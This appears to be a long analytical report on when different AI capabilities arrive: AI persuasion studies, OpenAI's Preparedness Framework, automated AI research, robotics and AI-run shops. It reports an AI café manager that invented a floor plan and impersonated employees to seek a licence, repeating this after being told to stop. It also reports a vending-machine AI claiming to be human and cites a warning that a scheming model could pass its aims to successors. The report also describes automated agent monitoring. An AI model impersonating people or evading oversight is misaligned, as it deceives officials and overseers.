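In the 2025 study, people kept between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion a month after talking to GPT-4o. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

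The fading of the effect matters less to a campaign that can talk to voters in the last week before an election. To change opinion for years, a campaign would probably have to talk to the same people more than once, and the study did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

### Persuasive power and reach

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part and was paid. Outside a study, most people ignore political messages, so a persuader first has to get their attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) examined both attention and persuasion. In its survey experiments, older Claude models were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates and real campaign advertisements. The team then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot.

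Only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement (about 0.9%) wrote the chatbot two or more messages, even with an offer of $1. Chen and colleagues assume that each conversation adds 5 percentage points to lasting support. At those rates, showing the advertisement to 100,000 people would produce about 880 conversations and 44 new supporters. A chatbot twice as persuasive would produce 88 new supporters, while the original chatbot would produce 500 if one person in ten agreed to talk.

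The team estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 for video advertising. But they assumed that advertisements keep 1% of the effect measured in surveys when shown in the real world, while chatbots keep all of it. The median expert they consulted expected advertisements to keep 14%, which would lower the cost of advertising to about $7 per voter. The estimate is therefore poor evidence that AI is cheaper.

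Ben Tappin, a co-author of the Hackenburg studies, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that some messages reach tens or hundreds of times as many people as a typical one, but very few are that much more persuasive. An AI with a modest advantage over human experts can't make up for reaching a hundredth as many people.

Hundreds of millions of people already use popular chatbots every week, though, sometimes to discuss politics, and no campaign has to attract them with an advertisement. The company that runs such a chatbot could, perhaps unintentionally, influence more people than any campaign that rents a persuasive model. According to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman now worries more about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover.

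### Evidence of harm

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* cites a survey in which 79% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Evidence from outside the laboratory shows that propagandists and campaigns use AI, but there is much less evidence about its effects.

One Russian propaganda site used AI to publish many more articles on a wider range of topics. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* reports that readers found these articles as persuasive and believable as those the site published before using AI. The finding doesn't show how many voters read the articles or changed their minds.

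According to sources that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, political campaigns and covert influence operations were using AI to hold text conversations with the public by 2026. This is closer to what the experiments tested, but it doesn't show that the conversations persuaded anyone. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), an essay by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and three co-authors, argues that the fears will probably prove exaggerated because most people will continue to read little political news. The essay predicts larger effects from cheaper propaganda, cheaper monitoring of what people say, and governments that build their preferred views into AI models.

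None of this work shows that AI has changed the opinion of a whole electorate, but such a change could be almost impossible to detect. Suppose a campaign's AI talks to 10% of voters and raises support among them by 5 percentage points. The campaign's overall support then rises by half a point, enough to decide a close election. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference between two otherwise identical electorates, a pollster would need to question about 157,000 people in each. In a real election, there is no identical electorate without the AI to compare with.

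### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In 2023 OpenAI made persuasion one of four categories of danger in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, alongside hacking, weapons and model autonomy. By April 2025 its recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Chen and colleagues object that OpenAI rated its o1 model mainly by how persuasive people thought its messages were, which is rarely a good guide to whether messages change minds.

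OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) then dropped the persuasion category. The new rules track a danger only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, can be measured, is new compared with what people could do in 2021, and is either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its criteria and many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It would instead rely on rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigations of misuse.

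Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, objected more strongly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had considered the original framework's coverage of persuasion a strength that other companies' frameworks lacked, and he disliked that OpenAI had not even kept it as a subject for further research.

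OpenAI's decision follows largely from how it defines severe harm. The definition counts deaths, injuries and financial losses, so a stolen election might not qualify however serious it was. The harm must also be immediate, and opinions usually change gradually. Difficulty of measurement seems a weaker reason for leaving persuasion out, since Hackenburg and colleagues were already running large experiments, although their tests against experts began six months after the decision. Usage rules can still prevent some harm, but they don't set a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must add safeguards or delay a release.

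OpenAI continued to consider persuasion where it contributes to another danger, such as when an AI system tricks people to carry out a cyberattack.

### A danger without a starting date

It is hard to say what the missing threshold should have been. Beating the best humans is an obvious choice, and AI had done that in written conversation by the time of the 2026 study. It may have done so earlier, because the newer GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points in the 2025 study, while the debaters moved it by 8.3 points about six months later. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different methods.

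Passing that level need not make AI suddenly more dangerous. Few voters would otherwise have spent 14 minutes with a world champion debater, so AI will often be talking to people whom no human would have tried to persuade. An AI no better than a random layperson could have more influence than the champion if it talked to a million people. The total effect depends roughly on a product:

people reached × share who engage × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts.

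Each of these can grow gradually, and none has an obvious value at which harm begins, so a cut-off can be arbitrary. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that nearly every model changed the decision of a voter simulated by an AI model more than half the time. A threshold of 50% would therefore barely distinguish one model from another.

The winning margin sets a sharp threshold in an election. A half-point shift does not change the winner if a candidate leads by ten points, but it can change the government if the lead is 0.2 points. No test of the model can locate this threshold, because it depends on the voters. The damage from a changed result is also harder to reverse than a change in one person's opinion, because that person can change their mind again next month, while the country may have to wait years for another election.

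Defences against AI persuasion can't be given a single date either. Telling people that they are talking to an AI seems to help little, since Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasiveness between chatbots that claimed to be human and chatbots that identified themselves as AI. Fact-checking would reduce false claims, but an accurate chatbot can still persuade by choosing which facts to mention. Persuasive AI can also do good, for example by talking people out of conspiracy theories. A forecaster would learn more from tracking how many people discuss politics with AI, and how much those conversations change their views, than from predicting the year AI becomes dangerously persuasive.

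## Automating AI research

AI's abilities in hacking, helping with biological weapons and persuasion have developed on different schedules so far. The best argument for a single date for transformative AI is that automated AI research could still make the remaining capabilities arrive close together. AI systems that do the work of making better AI systems might speed up progress so much that gaps of years shrink to months.

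### The compression argument

The argument needs four premises, and any one of them could fail.

1. AI can take over most of the work of improving AI, including the parts that people find hardest.
2. Progress then becomes several times faster, because nothing else that research needs, such as chips or data, holds it back.
3. The faster progress reaches the other abilities that matter, beyond those that help with AI research.
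4. Nothing outside AI research, such as an experiment of fixed length, keeps the thresholds apart.

Suppose two thresholds are five years apart at the ordinary rate of progress. If progress becomes five times faster on the day AI crosses the first threshold, the gap shrinks to one year. But suppose the second threshold also requires two years of physical trials, which AI can't shorten and which can't begin until AI has crossed the first. Then the gap will be at least two years, however fast the research goes, and longer if the trials can't begin until the research is finished.

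| Speed of progress | No trials | Trials alongside the research | Trials after the research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 5 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| 2 times faster | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 5 times faster | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 50 times faster | 5 weeks | 2 years | 2 years and 5 weeks |

People who agree on when AI will automate research still disagree about how much physical work stands in the way of rapid change. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a fast view, on which fully automated AI research produces vastly superhuman AI within months, before physical technology has changed much. That AI then invents within months, weeks or days what would have taken people centuries. On a slower view, AI progress speeds up dramatically only once machines also do the physical work behind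 AI, which presumably includes making chips and building power stations. The change would then take years, and people would see physical signs of it before AI could do all of a scientist's work. Both views end in rapid change, but the different capabilities arrive at nearly the same time only on the fast view.

### Four kinds of research work

AI is taking over different kinds of AI research work at different times, starting with coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

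The next kind of work is running an experiment that someone else has specified. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without failing any checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Verifiable rewards should help most on tasks like this one, which have a fixed goal and a score that a computer can check.

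Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, rated the suggestion above the human's choice 51% of the time when it came from the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time when it came from Mythos Preview. But at 127 other moments, when the human's choice was strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Claude is evidently useful as a second opinion, but the test is poor evidence that it could set the direction itself.

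The evidence conflicts on whether AI can invent research methods. In another Anthropic experiment, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on this and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The agents' method also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

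### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without a scoring rule. They obtained the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to rented processors. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any submission.

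They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and produced complete papers, and they needed help with only one technical fault, a bug in the software that ran them. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

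The agents' research judgement was much worse. Their first ideas resembled the original authors' own, but they discarded the most ambitious ones after weak tests on small datasets, some of which they had made up. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research.

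Two questions are a tiny sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when it was given one of the questions, so the problem was probably not specific to Claude. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, which suggests how the weakness might disappear. If AI can recognise bad research more reliably than it can produce good research, developers could use its reviews as a training signal for the part of the work that now lacks automatic scoring. But both papers were bad, so the rejections don't show that the reviewer can tell good research from bad.

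It is also unclear how much progress in AI depends on work of this kind. Anthropic argues that great new ideas come years apart and that most progress is incremental, with developers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, likewise attributes most efficiency gains to many small changes. Toby Ord includes "assuming AI research is just hill-climbing" among the fourteen errors he lists. He argues that researchers also have to notice which conceptual problems matter and invent new architectures, and that current systems have not shown they can do this.

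Even the incremental work may get harder as the easy gains run out. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare a research agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit. METR tested a similar idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which people had made a small language model train 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. The Decoder reports that six AI models, given an already highly optimised version and budgets of up to $10,000, made only small contributions. Kirgis and colleagues list another experiment on the same contest, in which the company Prime Intellect reported that its agents beat the human baseline. Differences in budgets and starting points may explain the conflicting results.

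### What the laboratories report about themselves

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

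Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks drawn from its internal records for July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude models investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and other Claude models assigned the levels. Claude therefore rated its own contribution, and no outsider has published a check of the ratings.

The jump from 1% to 26% may also look more sudden than the underlying change. An index that counts tasks above a threshold can rise quickly when steady improvement carries many of them over it at about the same time. Most of Anthropic's tasks were already close to the threshold, at AL3. The 26% figure also doesn't translate directly into speed. If the tasks Claude leads had taken 26% of the staff's time, and Claude now did them instantly, the work as a whole would go 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast.

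That calculation uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest remaining part limits the whole. If AI makes a share p of the work k times faster, the overall speed becomes

1 / (1 − p + p / k).

AI would have to cut the time research takes by at least 80% to make it five times faster. Human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, where engineers now produce code faster than people can check it. The company responds that people who no longer write code can direct many more projects at once. This is reasonable as long as there are enough chips to run those projects and enough good ideas to pursue.

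OpenAI said the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. This was also the company's own measurement, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. A chart from an OpenAI report, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. This is strong evidence that researchers use the agents, but it doesn't show how much research they get for the money.

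Staff surveys have the same limitation. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they would without AI, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be lower. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

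### Whether the loop sustains itself

A company could automate most of its research and still see progress slow down, because new ideas tend to become harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when AI could keep speeding up its own progress even if the numbers of researchers and chips stayed fixed. The paper calls this a self-sustaining acceleration. It is a weaker condition than an "intelligence explosion", in which capabilities would in theory become infinite within a finite time.

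The calculation starts from algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. It uses an estimate that efficiency has tripled each year. Research effort, counting both people and chips, has also roughly tripled each year, so each tripling of efficiency has required a tripling of effort. To keep up the pace without more people or chips, AI built with the better algorithms would have to triple the research effort by itself.

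On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a tripling of efficiency is worth about 7 points. So the question is how much more productive each additional point makes AI research. In symbols, the strength of the loop is

f = r × u × 6.5,

where r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort (here 1), and u is the proportional gain in research productivity per index point. The 6.5 is the number of points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e, about 2.7. If f is above 1, progress accelerates. If it is below 1 and the supply of people and chips stops growing, progress slows.

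The loop sustains itself when u reaches about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues use reports of how much AI helps engineers to estimate that u has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising lately. A u of 9% makes f about 0.6.

Cunningham and colleagues cite several estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency, and the result of their formula is sensitive to which one they use. The table shows three of these estimates.

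| Yearly gain in efficiency | Productivity gain needed per point | Strength of the loop at 9% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold (initial training only) | 15% | 0.6 |
| 3.5-fold (all of training) | 13% | 0.7 |
| 10-fold (all of training) | 7% | 1.2 |

On the highest estimate, the loop would already sustain itself. The error could also be in the other direction. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing much faster than people assume, each unit of it achieves less, and AI would have to help more than 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration very rough. It is most useful for showing what the companies would have to disclose for anyone to make a better estimate, starting with how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents.

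The compression argument does not actually need a self-sustaining loop. Suppose that growth in people and chips alone would improve algorithms at a rate g. The better AI that results adds f × g, the improvement from that adds f² × g, and so on, for a total of

g / (1 − f).

Algorithms eventually improve two and a half times as fast as they would without the loop if f is 0.6, and five times as fast, as in the example above, if f is 0.8. Even at 0.8, the loop is too weak to continue without more people and chips. Overall capabilities would speed up less than algorithms, because they also depend on the computing power used in training, which this loop does not increase.

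A period of acceleration could also end early. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI helps more with some parts of training than with others. Suppose training involves two processes that cost the same. If AI makes one 100 times cheaper and cannot improve the other, the total cost falls only by about half. Some improvements also have a ceiling. Low-level code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Experiments may be another limit, because an agent that thinks faster still has to wait for them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments.

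In a July note for METR, two of the paper's authors say the evidence for any one of these limits is not overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Genewein and colleagues expect friction to eventually bend the curve into an S-shape, but say nobody knows where.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", and he called for a broader slowdown because of it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump rejected the call. Amodei disagrees with Cunningham and colleagues less than it seems, because people use the term "recursive self-improvement" for different things. Some use it for any contribution by AI to better AI, which clearly exists. Anthropic's own essay uses it only for AI that designs and develops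 its successor without people. According to the company's index, this had not happened in any area it measured.

### Acceleration in some abilities and not others

The third premise may be the weakest. To improve algorithms, AI needs only the skills used in algorithm research. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, as distinct from the broad ones that raise economic output. Research skills and algorithms can improve each other at an accelerating rate while broad capabilities keep improving at their old pace, for instance because developers lack data on them. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin sees a similar divide within AI companies, where AI's performance on long, messy tasks could lag many years behind its coding.

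Faster progress in only some capabilities would push dates apart. Suppose that, at the ordinary rate of progress, AI is one year from some further threshold in hacking and five years from one in persuasion, a gap of four years. If all progress becomes five times faster, AI crosses the thresholds after 0.2 years and one year, and the gap shrinks to 0.8 years. If only hacking speeds up, because it draws on the same skills as AI research, the gap grows to 4.8 years.

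The division is probably less sharp than that. Cunningham and colleagues allow that progress could spread from coding and mathematics to work that is harder to check, and Anthropic expects the skills of an automated AI researcher to transfer to the rest of science. If AI research accelerates strongly, abilities close to programming will most likely arrive close together, and the others will follow after a delay that nobody can yet estimate. Genewein and colleagues similarly expect a series of transformations, as different fields make their breakthroughs, if progress keeps accelerating beyond human-level AI. They think that the idea of a single step could be wrong.

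Compression also cannot affect thresholds that AI has already crossed. OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking when Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research. Network defenders needed a separate date for hacking ability, whatever happens next.

### What acceleration would put at risk

Automated AI research could be dangerous while it is still used only inside the company developing it. Its public release date therefore matters much less than it does for hacking tools and persuasive chatbots, which do most of their harm once people outside the company can use them. Full automation is also too late a threshold, because research could speed up substantially before AI does all of it. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this.

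The most serious danger is that people lose control of the systems they are building. Anthropic worries that the rare misbehaviour of current models could become more frequent and harder to understand as each model builds the next. Ord warns that a scheming model could deliberately pass on its own aims while helping to design its successor, and so corrupt every later model.

Anthropic already relies mainly on automated systems to monitor its AI agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work on its main internal platform at any one time, and an automatic monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions. It blocked over 21,000 of them, or one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Many of the blocked actions may have been harmless, and 50 well-chosen cases may be enough. But if the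 number of agents grows and the number of human reviewers does not, people will see a shrinking share of the agents' work.

Automating AI research could also improve safety if it speeds up safety research as much as other AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper proposing ways to track this automation, leaves open whether it will. Mint reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one July week went to safety, or 12% counting only research that AI carried out. Safety research often needs less computing power than training a leading model, as Anthropic points out, so these shares do not measure the whole safety effort.

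A second danger is concentration of power. If the leading company starts to move five times faster, a one-year lead comes to represent five years of ordinary progress, and rivals have a strong reason to cut corners to avoid falling that far behind. Anthropic says it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but it thinks a pause by one company alone would mostly change who is in front.

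Acceleration would also leave less time to prepare for every other danger. Ord thinks an explosion is unlikely, but he considers this a serious problem even if the acceleration is temporary. With cars and guns, people encountered weak versions first and learned from harms they could survive. If AI makes five years of progress in one year, it may skip the systems that would have caused an alarming but limited accident and so prompted a new law or a better safeguard. Even if the accident happens, the response may come too late. If a legislature took two years to act while AI progressed at five times the usual speed, it would be regulating systems ten years of ordinary progress beyond the one that caused the accident.

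## Physical work and running a business

If AI research speeds up, physical work and business management are among the abilities most likely to lag behind. By early 2026, robots were picking goods in warehouses and driving taxis, but none could clean a whole kitchen. AI systems ran a shop and a café that year, and both lost money. The two kinds of work face different obstacles, so each may need its own date.

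### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that tasks people find hard can be easy for machines, and vice versa. For example, computers beat the best human chess players decades ago, but robots still struggle to unload a full dishwasher.

The usual explanation is that animals have been seeing, moving and gripping for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make them very good at it. People have done mathematics for only a few thousand years, so human skill at it is easier for a machine to beat.

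Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, discussed this explanation in a podcast from the first half of 2025. Erdil suggested guessing which skills evolution has refined by looking at how much people differ in them. Chess programs needed roughly a 100,000-fold improvement in computing power and software to get from the level of a middling club player to that of a world champion. Human brains differ very little in size and energy use, so such a wide range of skill suggests that evolution never optimised people for chess. If nearly everyone is about equally good at something, such as using a fork or, in Barnett's example, assembling IKEA furniture, it will probably be hard for a machine.

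Erdil called this a tendency with exceptions. One exception is recognising faces, an ancient skill that almost everyone has and that computers perform very well. They learned it from huge collections of labelled photographs, which suggests that a shortage of data is also part of the problem. Language models can learn from billions of pages that people had already written, but each example of robot movement requires a working robot or a detailed simulation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* calls this shortage of data the biggest constraint on general-purpose AI for robots.

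The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If evolution's head start is the main obstacle, robots may improve slowly however much companies spend. If the obstacle is data, a company could improve its robots quickly by putting enough of them to work.

### What robots can do

The best-known figure on household robots, a 12% success rate, comes from a test of simulated robots. *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a summary by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), states that robots succeed in "only 12% of real household tasks", and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) repeats the claim. The full AI Index report shows that the figure comes from the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which uses a collection of 1,000 activities in virtual homes. The activities are real only in that researchers chose them by asking people which chores they wanted robots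 to do. The best team completed 12.4% of its tasks, and scored about 26% when partly finished tasks earned credit.

A robot may do worse or better in a real home than in a simulation. It may do worse because real homes contain surprises that no programmer thought of, or better because the simulator handled cloth or water badly and penalised a movement that would have worked.

The length of the chores probably explains some of the low score. On RLBench, a simulated test of short tasks such as picking up and stacking objects, the best success rate rose from about 48% in 2022 to 89.4% by January 2026. A robot with an 89.4% chance of success at each step would finish a chore of 19 such steps about 12% of the time.

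The best evidence on real robots is *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey that Epoch AI published in February. It covers robots that act without human control, which excludes most factory robots because they repeat fixed movements.

| Task | Stage | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picking varied goods in a warehouse | Commercial use | Over 99% reliable, according to roboticists |
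| Delivering food | Pilot | Paying customers in small zones of a few cities |
| Folding basic laundry | Works in the laboratory | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Serious limits in the laboratory | Robots have shown parts of the job, but none has done all of it |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | One robot positions planks while a person does the screwing |

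Robots' slowness is less of a problem than it seems because they can work 20 hours a day. They typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, so in a day a robot can do what a person does in two to nearly seven hours.

The main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places. Most demonstrations use a robot trained for one task in one setting. Homes, unlike warehouses, can't be arranged around such a robot. In one sign of progress, the company Physical Intelligence trained a model on data from about 104 homes and says the model can tidy bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data, though it often fails on the first try.

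Contact also makes handling objects harder than moving around. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. This helps explain why driving is so far ahead of housework. By late 2025, Waymo's roughly 2,500 driverless taxis were making about 450,000 trips a week. METR had found that self-driving ability improved much more slowly than programming ability, but driving had a head start of many years, so slow improvement does not always mean a late arrival.

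Robots may have improved since February, and the simulated results are even older. However, a better score on a practised task would not show that a robot can transfer its skills to unfamiliar chores in unfamiliar homes.

### A vending machine, a shop and a café

Running a business requires little dexterity if someone else does the physical work. The startup Andon Labs has tested whether AI can do the rest. In 2025, it worked with Anthropic to put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small vending machine in Anthropic's office. According to instructions reproduced in Willison's *Project Vend* (2025), the model had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The machine lost money at first. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the model also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and staff persuaded it to give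 steep discounts.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco under an AI manager called Luna, which runs on Claude. Luna received $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees. It orders the stock, sets the prices and plans the shifts. The premises cost $7,500 a month. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that a little over $60,000 was left after five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI itself had cost about the same.

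The true loss is probably larger than $40,000. Five months' rent would be $37,500, and the AI's costs bring that to $57,500. Subtracting the revenue leaves $37,500, which accounts for nearly all of the fall in the balance without counting any wages or stock. Andon Labs formally employs the workers, so it may be paying some costs that the balance leaves out.

Luna made some ordinary management mistakes. It charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. It let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning, and Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law. Luna also had a weak memory. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the lateness policy it had written.

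Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that the company's café in Stockholm opened the same month under another AI manager, Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. Mona did much of the work of starting the business, including arranging electricity and broadband, applying for outdoor seating and hiring two baristas. Fortune (2026) reports that Mona conducted the phone interviews and made the job offers itself.

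Mona was worse at keeping track of basic facts. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Wiblin describes more serious failures. Mona invented the floor plan for its seating application and impersonated an Andon Labs employee to seek an alcohol licence. When told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

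The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. This does not prove that AI did worse than a person would have. Many new cafés fail, so a human manager might also have lost money in central Stockholm, and Andon Labs did not give one the same budget and premises for comparison. The AI's mistakes are better evidence, because a human manager would have known basic facts such as whether the café had a stove.

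### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The café later switched to a newer OpenAI model, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese news article. It was still unprofitable in November, when Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported that it made fewer than 10 sales on most days and that on many days the AI's running costs matched or exceeded the takings. Kenh14 attributes some of this to a decision over the summer to stop ordering pastries and fresh food because some had gone to waste, which drove away customers who wanted lunch. Kenh14 gives the wrong opening month for the café, so its details need some caution, but an AI manager could plausibly make the mistake of reducing a measurable cost at the expense of sales it couldn't measure.

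Simulated businesses allow a fairer comparison between models. According to Margondai and colleagues, every model tested in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' original simulation of a vending-machine business, had runs in which it fell into a loop of errors and never recovered. In its successor, Vending-Bench 2, models start with $500, and by July 2026 the best were finishing with about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier. The designers estimate that a good human player would make over $60,000. Another year of tenfold growth would take the models past that estimate, though the simulation leaves out real-world obstacles such as Swedish permits.

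Profits in the simulation may also understate how well AI could run a business. Wiblin notes that some recent models earn less because developers have trained them to behave more ethically, while the best strategy is cutthroat. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told reporters that more ruthless models made more profit in tests. Someone who did not care how an AI manager treated suppliers or staff might therefore have a competent one earlier than these experiments suggest.

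The remaining gap seems to depend on how messy the work is. GDPval, an OpenAI test, gives models well-defined tasks from 44 occupations. When it came out in September 2025, the best models beat experienced professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, although the graders were now AI models instead of people. On AA-Briefcase, which imitates a month of office work with thousands of disorganised files and conflicting demands, the same model met every requirement in only about 3% of tasks.

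Wiblin describes AI's progress on messy work as a move from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". He points out that nobody can yet measure whether AI is improving faster on messy work or on clean work, so the evidence doesn't show whether the gap between them is closing. An AI-run shop that made a profit against human competitors would be strong evidence that the gap is closing.

### Experience that takes time

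Toby Ord argues that even a superintelligent system might not be ready for senior jobs. He compares it to a brilliant new graduate, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level post but should not run Apple. That job requires knowledge of the company's culture, relationships with people who trust you, and experience of a few business cycles. Ord thinks such a system might need between six months and 20 years to become good at a senior job, and that some jobs would take much longer to learn than others.

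Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, notes several things that could shorten the delay. Many copies of an AI system could pool what they learn, each copy might need fewer examples than a person does, and companies could train the system in simulations. However, adding more copies would not let the system learn from events that have not happened yet.

Pooling therefore helps with some kinds of experience much more than others. Suppose a job requires E years of practice, n copies share it equally, and the results of an important decision take D years to appear. The delay is then at least

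max(E / n, D).

A thousand copies of an AI could together accumulate 20 years of practice in about a week. But if it takes two years to find out whether opening a new branch was wise, the delay, D, is still at least two years. Records of other people's decisions could reduce D, as they do for business students, and so could a simulation that predicted the results correctly. Relying on a simulation is risky, though. The best strategy in Vending-Bench 2 involves talking suppliers into giving away stock almost for free, so an AI that mastered the benchmark might be no better at running a real shop.

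Learning by trial and error in real businesses would be very expensive. Ord remarks that an AI learning to run a café this way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. But his argument applies mainly to senior jobs. A system that could do every entry-level office job would change the labour market long before anyone trusted it to run a company like Apple.

### Two forecasts from the same evidence

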